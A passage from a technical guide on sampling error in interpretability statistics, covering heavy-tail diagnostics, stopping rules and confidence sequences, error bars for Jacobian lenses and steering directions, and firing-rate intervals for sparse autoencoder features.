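3. If effects can be negative, do the same for the lower tail and keep the larger k.

When k is positive, the share of values above a high level y falls roughly in proportion to y^(−1/k). With k = 0.25, effects ten times as large are ten thousand times as rare, but with k = 0.5 they are only a hundred times as rare. The variance is infinite at k = 0.5 because the squared values grow as fast as their frequency falls, and at k = 1 the mean doesn't exist either.

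For an ordinary average with an ordinary MCSE, the cut-off is therefore 0.5. Vehtari and colleagues allow values up to 0.7 if the user applies Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest values with typical ones from the fitted distribution. Smoothing makes the variance finite at the price of some bias. Keeping the error near 10% then takes roughly 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws, which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. Above 0.7 the bias also outweighs the random error, so the MCSE no longer describes the accuracy of the estimate. With fewer than about 2,000 draws, the limit for a smoothed average is lower:

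1 − 1/log₁₀(n),

or 0.5 for 100 prompts and 0.67 for 1,000. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same pair of limits to decide when to trust its weighted averages.

*pareto diagnostics*, a guide from the developers of the MCMC program Stan, applies convergence diagnostics to 4,000 simulated draws from each of six distributions centred on zero. All six had an R-hat of 1.0 and a rank-based ESS of 2,284. The distribution with the heaviest tail has no mean, but the software still reported an average of 0.33 and an MCSE of 1.5. Its k-hat was 1.0. Another distribution, with a finite mean but infinite variance, had an unremarkable MCSE of 0.13 and a k-hat of 0.69.

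Patching effects have finite variance, since a fixed model and a finite list of prompts give a finite range of effects. But Vehtari and colleagues point out that when the upper limit lies far beyond the largest value in the sample, the average behaves as if there were no limit. A high k-hat then means that the square-root rule does not yet apply at this sample size. A low k-hat is less conclusive, because the fit uses only the prompts in the sample. In the example with one rare prompt in a hundred, a sample with no rare prompts would give a low value.

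### Medians and trimmed means

The first response to a high k-hat is to read the extreme prompts. Their extreme values may come from a bug, a ratio with a tiny denominator, or a rare type of text that deserves its own analysis. If researchers can recognise that type of text in advance, they can sample it more heavily and then weight it down to its true share. The Jacobians used to build a J-lens can also have heavy tails, in which case a few prompts may shape the whole matrix.

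Extreme values barely affect robust averages such as the median and the trimmed mean. Stan's guide notes that infinite variance is no problem for someone interested only in quantiles, such as the median. However, unless the distribution is symmetric, robust averages estimate a different quantity from the mean. In the example, the mean effect is 0.10, the median is 0.006, and the mean after trimming 5% from each end is 0.01. The median correctly describes a typical prompt, on which the head does almost nothing, but it would be the wrong number for a claim about the head's total contribution, because nearly all of that comes from the rare prompts. A researcher who trims should choose the percentage before seeing the results and state that the target is the trimmed mean.

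### Rules for stopping

Under a fixed-width stopping rule, you add prompts until the half-width of the confidence interval falls below a chosen value. Roy describes a version that also requires a minimum simulation length and adds 1/n to the half-width. Both precautions guard against stopping too early because the first few values happened to be close together. For MCMC, Roy cites a suggested minimum of 10,000 draws. For independent prompts, a minimum of a few hundred is usually enough, since 200 give the SD to within about 5% for bell-shaped data.

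Relative rules compare the half-width with the average or with the SD. The table shows how many independent prompts each rule requires when the SD is 1.1.

| Stop when the half-width is below | Average of 0.42 | Average of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 logits | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| 10% of the average | 2,640 | 291,000 |
| 5% of the SD | 1,537 | 1,537 |

A rule based on the average suits large effects, but sampling might never stop for a component that has no effect. The rule based on the SD amounts to requiring a certain ESS, and Vats and Knudson use it to replace the cut-off of 1.1. In MCMC the ESS has to be monitored because it is unknown until the chain has run. With independent prompts, the required number is known before the experiment begins: 1,537. If the prompts share templates, the ESS has to reach 1,537, which can take many more prompts. In either case the precision in logits depends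 on the SD, so the fixed-width rule is better for most claims about effect sizes.

Different stopping rules can end the same chain at very different lengths. In Roy's well-tuned chain, R-hat fell below 1.1 within 100 draws, when the estimate was 1.109 with a standard error of 0.111. A fixed-width rule with a half-width of 0.005 required 323,693 draws.

### Looking more than once

Repeatedly checking the interval's width to decide when to stop does little harm. For normally distributed data, the sample mean and sample SD are independent, so stopping when the SD is small does not favour high or low means. This independence fails when the data are skewed or heavy-tailed, which is another reason to set a minimum number of prompts.

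Checking results repeatedly raises the false positive rate when the decision to stop depends on the average itself. Suppose a head has no effect and the researcher stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes zero. With one check, the false positive rate is 5%. It rises to 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit, because each check is another opportunity for the interval to exclude zero by chance.

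A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval for each sample size, with a 95% chance that *all* of the intervals contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes the difference to moving "for all t", where t is the sample size, inside the probability statement. The guarantee therefore holds even if the researcher looks after every prompt, stops for any reason, or continues after planning to stop.

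Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct such intervals with guarantees at every sample size. The guarantees require an assumption about the data, for instance that scores lie between known limits. Raw logit differences have no such convenient limits. For these, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, prove a large-sample version that uses the ordinary SD and needs only slightly more than a finite variance. With the tuning that Howard and colleagues derive, the 95% half-width is

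MCSE × √[ (1 + m/(8.2n)) × ln(400 × (1 + 8.2n/m)) ],

where m is the sample size at which the researcher wants the interval to be tightest relative to the MCSE. This value has to be fixed before the data arrive.

This interval is wider than the ordinary one. At n = m the multiplier is about 3.04 instead of 1.96, so reaching the same width takes 2.4 times as many prompts. The multiplier then rises slowly, to about 3.6 at n = 100m, so it is safer to set m too low than too high. A more elaborate version in Howard and colleagues' paper stays below twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude of sample size. Like the MCSE, the large-sample version relies on an SD that is too small if the sample misses the rare prompts.

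Researchers who plan only a few looks at the data can get narrower intervals than a confidence sequence gives by dividing the 5% error between the looks. For five looks, this means using 99% intervals, with a multiplier of 2.58. At about twenty looks the multiplier reaches 3.0, and the intervals are about as wide as those from a confidence sequence, which doesn't limit the number of looks.

### From pilot to stop

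The steps below use an invented study of whether a head's mean effect exceeds 0.2 logits. Its prompts are independent. If they came from templates, n would be the number of templates and the SD would be taken across the template averages.

1. **Write down the rule.** The researcher will stop when the interval lies entirely above or entirely below 0.2, or after 2,000 prompts.
2. **Run a pilot and set it aside.** The 200 prompts from before serve as the pilot, with an average of 0.42 and an SD of 1.1. The k-hat is 0.2, and the largest effects come from unremarkable prompts.
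3. **Plan the size.** The true effect could well be smaller than 0.42. If it is 0.35, the half-width has to fall below 0.15, which takes about (3.04 × 1.1 / 0.15)² ≈ 500 prompts. The researcher therefore sets m to 500.
4. **Run fresh prompts in random order.** Each batch has 200 prompts, and the researcher saves every value.
5. **Compute the interval after each batch.** The table shows the results, with an ordinary interval for comparison.
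6. **Stop when the rule says so.** If the study had reached 2,000 prompts with 0.2 still inside the interval, the result would be "undecided", reported with that interval.
7. **Repeat the checks on the final sample.** These are k-hat, the extreme prompts, and the averages for each source of text.

| Prompts | Average | SD | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.16 to 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.54 |
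| 400 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.24 to 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| 600 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.50 |

The ordinary interval excludes 0.2 after 400 prompts, but it does not account for the repeated looks. The confidence sequence excludes 0.2 after 600, and the researcher stops there. Because the rule allowed at most ten looks, 99.5% intervals would also have been valid and slightly narrower, at ±0.13 after 600 prompts. They would not have been valid for looks beyond the limit of 2,000 prompts.

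The researcher can now report a mean effect of 0.36, with a 95% confidence sequence of 0.22 to 0.50 at the third look. Continuing the same sequence until the interval narrows to ±0.05 would take about 5,500 prompts in total. If the researcher needs that precision, a new sample of 2,000 prompts with a single look at the end would require fewer additional prompts.

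## Lenses and directions: uncertainty of matrices and vectors

The mean effect of one head is a single number, so one interval can describe its uncertainty. A Jacobian lens has a matrix for every layer, and if the model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, each matrix has almost 17 million entries. Every entry is a prompt average with its own MCSE, but there are too many to read individually. Users of a lens want to know whether it would show the same words if it were fitted to different prompts, which depends on how the errors in all the entries combine.

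### Fitting the Jacobian lens

For layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens as

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The expectation E runs first over pairs of positions within each prompt, with t′ at or after t, and then over prompts.

The default corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs of positions, so the lens averages more than eight million Jacobians, but the sample size for the error bar is still 1,000.

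The published pseudocode gets one row of the matrix from each backward pass. It places a gradient of 1 on one dimension of the final layer at every position, runs the pass, and averages the gradients that arrive at each earlier layer. A model with 1,024 dimensions therefore needs 1,024 backward passes per prompt, which makes prompts much more expensive than in attribution patching. The pass also adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, so for 128-token sequences the matrix comes out 64.5 times too large. This doesn't affect the words, because the readout normalises the result:

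lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. For the same reason, errors in the lens matter only relative to its size.

### The sweep from 1 to 1,000 prompts

Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between 1 and 1,000 sequences and scored them on two tests. The first uses prompts on which the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". A lens recovers the concept at k if the word is among its top k words at any layer, and the score summarises the share of concepts recovered over a range of k. The second test removes the lens's direction for the concept from the residual stream and measures how much the model's output changes. With as few as ten sequences, the J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved it only modestly.

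The curves' error bars are labelled "standard errors" with no indication of what varies. Gurnee and colleagues describe no refits on fresh sequences, so the bars probably reflect the limited number of test items. If so, they show how one lens's score might change with other test items, but not how it might change if the lens were fitted to ten other sequences. A researcher who saved the per-prompt matrices could measure this second kind of variation with little extra work, by dividing the 1,000 sequences into 100 disjoint sets of ten, fitting a lens to each, and scoring all 100 lenses on the same items. The SD of those scores is the standard error due to the fitting prompts. The full lens uses all 1,000 sequences, so the corpus contains no replicates of it, and its error has to be calculated with a formula or estimated by comparing lenses fitted to each half of the corpus.

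Gurnee and colleagues also note that Jacobians from single positions or prompts are sometimes so heavy-tailed that the choice of estimator matters. They tried leaving out positions with unusually large activations, leaving out prompts with unusually large Jacobians, and replacing the mean across prompts with a median for each entry. Results were fairly similar across five recipes, each tried with both means and medians, and the mean was slightly better at recovering concepts in their preferred recipe. A researcher fitting a new lens can run the k-hat check on the norms of the per-prompt matrices. The entry-by-entry median is harder to interpret than the median of a single score because it depends on the coordinate system, so rotating the residual stream before taking medians would give a different lens.

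### The error of a whole matrix

The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let Gᵢ be the matrix from prompt i, Ḡ the average over n independent prompts, and J the population mean. Let V be the total variance, meaning the variances of all the entries added together. The squared error of each entry averages its variance divided by n, so

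mean of ‖Ḡ − J‖² = V/n.

Estimating V does not require storing the per-prompt matrices, which is fortunate, since a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 67 megabytes and a thousand of them take 67 gigabytes for each layer. One number per prompt, the squared norm of its matrix, is enough:

estimated squared error = [average of ‖Gᵢ‖² − ‖Ḡ‖²] / (n − 1).

A split-half check reaches the same quantity by another route. Suppose A and B are the averages over two random halves of the prompts. Each contains only n/2 prompts, so its squared error averages 2V/n. The errors are independent, so their variances add when we subtract one half from the other:

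mean of ‖A − B‖² = 2V/n + 2V/n = 4V/n.

This is four times the squared error of the full average. So half the norm of the difference, ‖A − B‖ / 2, estimates the error of Ḡ. If the halves differ by 20% of the lens's norm, the full lens is off by about 10%.

This would be a poor estimate for a single number, because two halves can agree by luck. With a matrix, the halves rarely agree by luck in all of its many directions at once. If the noise spreads evenly over 100 independent directions, the estimated error is usually within about 7% of the correct value. The estimate becomes erratic again if a few huge Jacobians dominate the noise.

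The main advantage of keeping both halves is that they allow checks for which no simple formula exists. The researcher can compare their top words, their leading directions or their benchmark scores. Fits that run on several machines produce the pieces anyway. For instance, *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a publicly released lens, combines four shards of 250 web passages each. With K equal shards, the estimated squared error of the overall average is

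[sum of ‖shard average − overall average‖²] / (K × (K − 1)),

which for two shards reduces to the split-half rule. As with batch means, passages from one book all have to go into the same half or shard, and the order has to be random first.

A replication of the J-lens on GPT-2-medium, an open model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, fitted the lens to 128-token passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It compared lenses fitted on disjoint halves of the prompts and found that the error followed the square-root rule at each layer, falling in proportion to 1/√n. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about sixteen times as many prompts for the same relative precision. If 100 prompts are enough for layer 20, layer 4 needs about 1,600. The number of prompts alone is therefore not enough to determine how precise the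 lens is at each layer.

Sampling error could affect how people interpret the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that readouts from roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers were noisy and largely uninterpretable. The logit lens, which isn't estimated from a sample, also gives meaningless words there, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason. A split-half comparison at each layer would show how much sampling error contributes.

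### From the cosine between halves to the cosine with the truth

Researchers often compare directions and lenses by their cosine, which ignores overall size. Neuroscientists have a formula for a closely related problem. They record a brain's response to the same pictures several times, average the recordings, and ask how well even a perfect model could predict an average that still contains noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analyse the usual answer, which is to correlate the averages of two halves and apply a correction. A correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting their means, so the same correction works for lenses. If r is the cosine between the halves, then

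cosine between full average and truth ≈ √(2r / (1 + r)).

To see why, let S = ‖J‖² and e = V/n. When noise spreads over many directions, the noise in one half is nearly perpendicular both to J and to the noise in the other half. The inner product of the two halves is therefore about S, and each half has squared length S + 2e, so r ≈ S / (S + 2e). The full average has squared length S + e, and its cosine with J is √(S / (S + e)). Solving the first expression for e and substituting it into the second gives the formula.

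A cosine of 0.80 between halves thus implies a cosine of about √(1.6 / 1.8) = 0.94 between the full average and the true matrix. Even at 0.94, the angle between them is about 19 degrees, and the error is 35% as long as the true matrix. A second lens fitted to the same number of new prompts would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the first.

The correction assumes that both halves have the same true mean, equal amounts of noise, and no noise in common. Maier and colleagues show what happens when these assumptions fail. Noise that the recordings share counts as signal and makes the estimate too high, as would happen for a lens if both halves contained near-copies of one passage. If the signal differs between recordings, the estimate is too low, as it would be for a lens if one half contained more program code than the other. When the signal is very weak, r is sometimes negative, and replacing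 those values with zero raises the average estimate. Maier and colleagues average the result over many random splits so that it doesn't depend on one particular split, but this adds no new data.

With a Jacobian lens, part of the agreement between halves is also guaranteed. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so with the pseudocode's scaling, every prompt's matrix includes the identity matrix as a term, and both halves share it exactly. A researcher interested in what the layers contribute should subtract the identity from both halves before taking the cosine.

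### When the matrix, its readouts and its scores settle

A ranking of words can be stable while the matrix behind it is still quite inaccurate. Take a fixed activation h and two words a and b, whose unembedding vectors are w_a and w_b. Apart from the normalisation, which can't change their order if any fixed gains are included in the vectors, the lens puts a ahead of b by

(w_a − w_b) · Ḡh = average of (w_a − w_b) · Gᵢh.

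The lead is an average of one number per prompt, so its MCSE is calculated in the usual way. Suppose "Mars" leads "Venus" by 0.6 on average, with an SD of 5 across prompts. With ten prompts the MCSE is 1.6, so the order could easily reverse in another sample. With a thousand prompts it is 0.16, and the order is very unlikely to reverse. If the lead were 10, ten prompts would be plenty. Checking one pair of words takes little compute, because placing w_a − w_b on the final layer requires one backward pass per prompt instead of one for every dimension.

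Besides matrix error, the GPT-2-medium replication measured how well each lens agreed with a reference lens on the top five words as the number of prompts grew. This agreement can overstate the accuracy of the lens if the reference was fitted to the same prompts. After n of N prompts, the squared distance to the final average is V/n − V/N, which reaches zero at the end of the run whether or not the final average is accurate. Fitting the reference to separate prompts avoids this problem.

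The estimate of a matrix can also converge long before a readout does. In GPT-2-medium, the strongest channels of the lens have about ten times the gain of the direct path through the residual stream, and they favour grammar and punctuation over content. The matrix's norm depends mostly on these channels. If a second direction is a tenth as strong as the first, it accounts for about 1% of the squared norm, so its estimate could be completely wrong while the relative error of the matrix was only 10%.

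Benchmark scores usually stabilize with fewer prompts than individual rankings or directions do. An intermediate concept counts as recovered if it ranks in the top k at any layer, so when k is five, a shift from first to fifth doesn't change the score. Averaging over items also cancels errors that help on one item and hurt on another. The ten-prompt result for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore good evidence that a small corpus is enough to recover known concepts of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it is enough to estimate the exact ranking on one prompt or a direction that somebody wants to interpret.

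Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured several kinds of convergence on one matrix. Their method uses a frozen image model to estimate how different two images look to a person. They compute the Jacobian J of the model's output with respect to an early feature vector, and average JᵀJ over patches from many images. The averaged matrix describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. They keep the 64 most sensitive of the 384 directions.

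Computing full Jacobians would require a backward pass for every output dimension, so they send random "probe" vectors backwards instead. With n image crops and P probes for each, the squared error has the same form as for patching with repeated noise draws:

V_image/n + V_probe/(n × P).

They used four crops from each of 100 photographs and eight probes per crop. They calculated that the choice of images contributes an error of about 14% of the matrix's norm, and the probes at most about 20%. Two refits with fresh crops and probes each differed from the released matrix by 8.4%. The difference between two independent fits is √2 times the error of either, so the released matrix's actual error was about 6%, smaller than calculated. However, if the refits drew their crops from the same 100 photographs, this figure leaves out some of the variation between photographs.

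The refits kept nearly the same 64 directions, with an overlap of 0.962 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.17. Each set also captured all but 0.35% of the sensitivity that the other did. This loss is small because the directions that differ between fits tend to lie near the cut-off, where swapping one for another has little effect on the sensitivity captured. In an earlier version of the method, a fit to ten images had an overlap of 0.877 with the 100-image fit, but the agreement with human ratings changed by 0.00025. Ten images were therefore enough to predict the ratings but not to describe the directions, and a researcher who checked only the agreement with ratings would have missed this.

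Saini and colleagues also fitted the method to two disjoint sets of 50 images, with two random seeds each, and report overlaps of 0.935 to 0.963 with the full fit. Because the full fit includes the images in both sets, the overlap between the fits to the two sets, which they do not report, would be a stricter test.

A lens can score poorly for reasons other than sampling noise. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested how often the lens recovers the model's own top next word on 60 held-out prompts, and it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. The code passed two checks, including a comparison of its gradients with the effects of small actual changes to the network. In Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the lens is meant to show intermediate concepts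 rather than anticipate the output. On GPT-2-medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the lens improved its next-token score at every layer, and at layer 12 it scored higher than the logit lens (0.294 versus 0.275). That correction uses no additional prompts, so the original deficit was not mainly sampling error, and more prompts would probably not have helped.

### Noise makes norms too large

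Errors in a single average are as likely to be positive as negative, at least for large n. The norm of a matrix is different, because squaring the entries turns errors of either sign into extra length. On average,

mean of ‖Ḡ‖² = ‖J‖² + V/n.

With a true norm of 1, a total variance of 100 and n = 100, the expected squared norm is 1 + 100/100 = 2, half of which is noise. The table shows the same case at other sample sizes.

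| Prompts | Expected squared norm | Share that is noise | Cosine between halves | Cosine with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Comparing norms is therefore risky when the noise levels differ. A layer can seem to have a stronger effect on the output just because its Jacobians vary more between prompts, or because its average uses fewer prompts. Subtracting the estimate of V/n from the squared norm corrects for this. Alternatively, the researcher can multiply the corresponding entries of the two halves and add up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected sum is ‖J‖².

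Noise also inflates a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares sum to the squared norm, so noise adds V/n to that sum. How much this matters depends on how the noise spreads. Suppose the matrix in the example has 1,000 rows and columns, and each entry has the same error, which at n = 100 is 0.001. The noise alone would have singular values between 0 and about 2 × 0.001 × √1,000 = 0.063. If the true matrix has one singular value of 1 and the rest are zero, the estimate has one near 1 and 999 spurious ones below about 0.063. Its leading direction is accurate to about two degrees, although the cosine between the whole matrix and the truth is only 0.71. But if the true matrix has a thousand singular values of about 0.03 each, the noise is as strong as the signal in every direction.

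Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, use two classical bounds to study how the parts of the Jacobian that vary between contexts affect the average. The same bounds apply to sampling error. Let s be the largest singular value of the error matrix. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of the estimate differs from the true one by more than s. Wedin's theorem concerns the leading k directions. If the k-th true singular value exceeds the next one by a gap larger than s, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated sets of directions is at most

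s / (gap − s).

With s = 0.063 and a gap of 0.5, the angle is at most about 8 degrees. With a gap of 0.1, the bound on the sine of the angle exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the angle at all. Two singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can rotate into each other from one sample to the next while the plane they span stays about the same. Comparing the planes, as Saini and colleagues do with their overlap, is therefore better than matching vectors one by one.

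Noise also makes a matrix seem to use more directions than it does. In the GPT-2-medium lens, capturing 90% of the variance in the spectrum took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer. Some of that long tail could be noise, but a matrix can have a long tail without noise, as the identity matrix does because it uses every dimension equally. Estimating the matrix separately from each half of the prompts can distinguish these explanations. The researcher takes each pair of input and output directions from one half's matrix and measures how strongly the other half's matrix connects them. The noise in the second matrix is independent of the choice of directions, so it adds nothing on average, and the measured strength of a spurious pair averages close to zero.

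Even with unlimited prompts, the singular values of an averaged matrix are not the average of the individual prompts' singular values. Ostrow and colleagues construct a case in which every prompt's matrix has the same steeply falling singular values, but the directions they belong to are shuffled from prompt to prompt. The average then approaches a matrix whose singular values are all equal. With two directions, if half the prompts have strengths of 1 and 0.1 and the other half have 0.1 and 1, both directions average 0.55. These equal singular values are a property of the estimand, but a lens fitted to a few prompts would still have uneven ones. A leading singular value that keeps falling as prompts accumulate therefore does not mean that the fit has gone wrong.

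### Directions that average poorly

The shuffled case is one example of a more general property that Ostrow and colleagues call context coherence. Take an input direction v and the response Gv that it produces in each context. The context coherence of v is

ρ = length of the average response / average length of the responses.

ρ is 1 if v pushes the output the same way in every context, and close to zero if the responses point in unrelated directions and cancel in the average. The lens favours directions with high coherence, which is the purpose of averaging over prompts.

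Coherence also determines how many prompts a direction needs. Suppose all the responses have length 1. Their average has length ρ, and their total variance is 1 − ρ², because the mean squared length is 1 and the average accounts for ρ² of it. The relative error of the average response is therefore

√[(1 − ρ²) / (ρ² × n)].

A relative error of 10% requires 24 prompts for a direction with a coherence of 0.9, 300 for one with 0.5, and 9,900 for one with 0.1. All three require more prompts if the lengths of the responses vary. A lens averaged over 1,000 prompts can be precise about its most coherent directions and still have an error of about 31% for a direction with a coherence of 0.1. This could help explain why ten prompts work so well on a benchmark of easily named concepts, if those concepts lie mostly along coherent directions.

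Ostrow and colleagues measured coherence in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted each lens to 512 Wikipedia articles and tested its 50 leading directions on 80 other passages from news stories, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. Coherence fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, although the J-lens directions remained more coherent than random ones. Testing on separate passages was sensible, because a direction chosen for its consistent effect on some passages will look more consistent on those passages than it is in general.

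Noise also inflates measured coherence, because its numerator is a norm. If the responses in 80 contexts had equal lengths and unrelated directions, their average would have about 1/√80, or 11%, of the length of one response. Without a correction, a measured coherence near 0.11 is therefore compatible with a true value of zero.

A direction with low coherence may still have a large effect in every context, but a different one each time. Saini and colleagues keep such directions by squaring the Jacobian before averaging, so that responses of opposite sign cannot cancel. Their matrix measures how much the output changes, while the J-lens measures which way it changes on average. A weak, unstable direction in a J-lens may therefore reflect a strong effect that depends on context, and adding prompts would only make the estimate of its average strength more precise.

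### Directions from sixteen pairs of prompts

A difference-of-means direction has only a few thousand entries, but researchers often fit it to very few prompts. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* uses 16 pairs of prompts for each concept. One pair contrasts a question about building an explosive device at home with one about building a birdhouse. The direction points from the mean activation for harmless prompts to the mean for harmful ones. The score is the distance between the two means divided by the pooled SD of the prompts along that direction.

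The 8.37σ estimate discussed earlier lay above its bootstrap interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ because the same pairs determined both the direction and its score.

As an extreme case, suppose activations vary independently in k directions, with an SD of 1 in each, and the harmful and harmless prompts do not differ at all. In each direction, the means of two groups of 16 still differ by about √(2/16) by chance. Over k directions, these differences combine into a distance of about √(k/8). The fitted direction points exactly along this difference, and the prompts have an SD of about 1 around their means, so the score is about √(k/8). With 100 such directions, it would be 3.5σ, the paper's threshold for considering a model's safety training intact.

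The chance level in the actual experiment must have been much lower for some models. Two Llama base models, which have had no instruction tuning, scored only 0.69σ and 0.48σ. Activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes the effective k small. But the method also scores the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth on the same 16 pairs and keeps the one with the highest score. Picking the maximum of several noisy scores raises the estimate further.

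If the groups were really separated by 4σ along one direction, with the same noise in 100 dimensions, the score on the fitting pairs would be √(16 + 12.5) = 5.3σ. On fresh pairs, the fitted direction would separate the groups by only 16 / 5.3 = 3.0σ, because noise has tilted it away from the best direction. The 5.3σ figure overstates how well either direction works. The 3.0σ figure is correct for the fitted direction but understates the 4σ that a perfectly estimated direction would achieve. The paper suggests cross-validation for future versions, with each pair scored using a direction fitted to the other pairs. That procedure would also have to include choosing the layer.

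The bootstrap can also err on the high side. The paper recommends reporting the lower end of the interval as the more honest summary, but this would raise the scores of the two base models, because their intervals (0.76σ to 2.70σ and 0.52σ to 1.63σ) lie entirely above the estimates of 0.69σ and 0.48σ. Norm inflation is a likely reason, if each resample computes a new direction. Resampling adds noise to the gap between the means, and when the real gap is small, the noise mostly makes it longer.

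Sampling noise also affects comparisons between two models. To detect tampering, the paper compares a model's direction with that of a trusted copy and requires a cosine above 0.8. Both directions come from the same 16 pairs, so they share much of their sampling noise, and an unmodified copy gets a cosine of exactly 1.00. In the invented case with a 4σ separation, two directions fitted to different sets of 16 pairs on the same, unmodified model would have a cosine of only 16 / 28.5 = 0.56. In the paper, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with weights edited to remove refusals had a cosine of 0.55 with the original. That figure reflects a real change in the model because both directions came from the same prompts, but sampling noise alone could have produced it if each model had been given different prompts.

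## Feature firing rates and other feature statistics

Every prompt contributes to every entry of a lens, but a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens can therefore be more than enough to estimate one feature's statistics but include only three tokens on which another feature is active.

### From a token sample to feature statistics

The researcher runs the language model on a sample of text and passes each token's activation through the autoencoder. This gives one number per feature and token, which is zero wherever the feature doesn't fire. If a feature fires on c of N tokens, the usual statistics are:

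- **Firing rate:** c/N.
- **Mean activation when active:** the sum of the feature's activations, divided by c.
- **Share of dead features:** the share of all features with c = 0.
- **Top-activating examples:** the passages on which the feature's activation is highest.
- **Automatic explanation score:** one language model reads some activating examples and describes what they have in common, a second uses the description to predict where the feature fires, and the score measures how well it does.

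Reporting a firing rate requires defining "fires". BatchTopK autoencoders keep only the strongest activations in a whole batch, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this dependence by giving each feature a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens to match the feature's BatchTopK firing rate. It then measures firing rates on 35 million tokens. The threshold for a feature that fires once per million tokens would be based on only about five firings, and measuring the rate on more tokens would not correct a badly set threshold.

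The firing rate also depends on whether it is measured per word occurrence or per text sample. *Many Are My Names* (2026) counts a feature as firing in a sample if it fires on any occurrence of a word such as "you", and samples containing the word have about two occurrences. If the feature fires independently on each occurrence, a rate of 0.40 per occurrence becomes 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 per sample, so the paper raises its minimum rate from 0.40 to 0.60 for these words. But if the feature always fired on both occurrences or neither, the rate per sample would still be 0.40.

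### The error in a rare rate

A feature that fires once per million tokens fires about 10 times in a sample of 10 million. If tokens were independent, this count would have a variance of about 10 and a standard error of about √10 ≈ 3.2, or 32% of the count. The relative error of a low firing rate is about 1/√c, where c is the number of firings, so it depends almost entirely on c. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 firings, or about 100 million tokens for this feature.

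When a feature fires only a few times, the interval for its firing rate should be exact and not symmetric. For rare events, the Clopper–Pearson interval is nearly the same as the exact interval for a Poisson count, which is shown here.

| Firings observed | Relative error | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 32% | 4.8 to 18.4 |
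| 100 | 10% | 81 to 122 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 939 to 1,064 |

Dividing the interval for the number of firings by the number of tokens gives an interval for the firing rate. For example, ten firings in 10 million tokens give an interval of 0.48 to 1.84 firings per million tokens.

The same error affects filters. At a cut-off of one token in ten thousand, a borderline feature fires about 100 times in a million tokens, give or take 20. The filter will keep some features whose true rate is just below the cut-off and remove some whose true rate is just above it.

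### What "dead" means

A feature with true firing rate p has probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), of never firing in N independent tokens. This probability falls to 5% when pN = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of a feature that never fired is about 3/N. (The table's 3.7 is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% on each side.) A feature called "dead" because it never fired in 10 million tokens may just be too rare to appear in that sample, with a true rate as high as one in 3.3 million.

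Definitions of a dead feature differ widely in how rarely it must fire. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, excluded features that did not fire in 100,000 inputs, which gives an upper bound on the firing rate of 30 per million. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) calls a feature dead if it was not selected on any of the last 10 million training activations, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per million. By that rule, at most 3 of the 16,384 features were dead at any recorded checkpoint.

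However, some of that paper's autoencoders were given only 12,288 distinct activations, repeated over 32.8 million presentations. A window of 10 million then contains each activation about 800 times. The repeats add little information about new text, so the relevant N is closer to 12,288 and the bound is about 240 per million.

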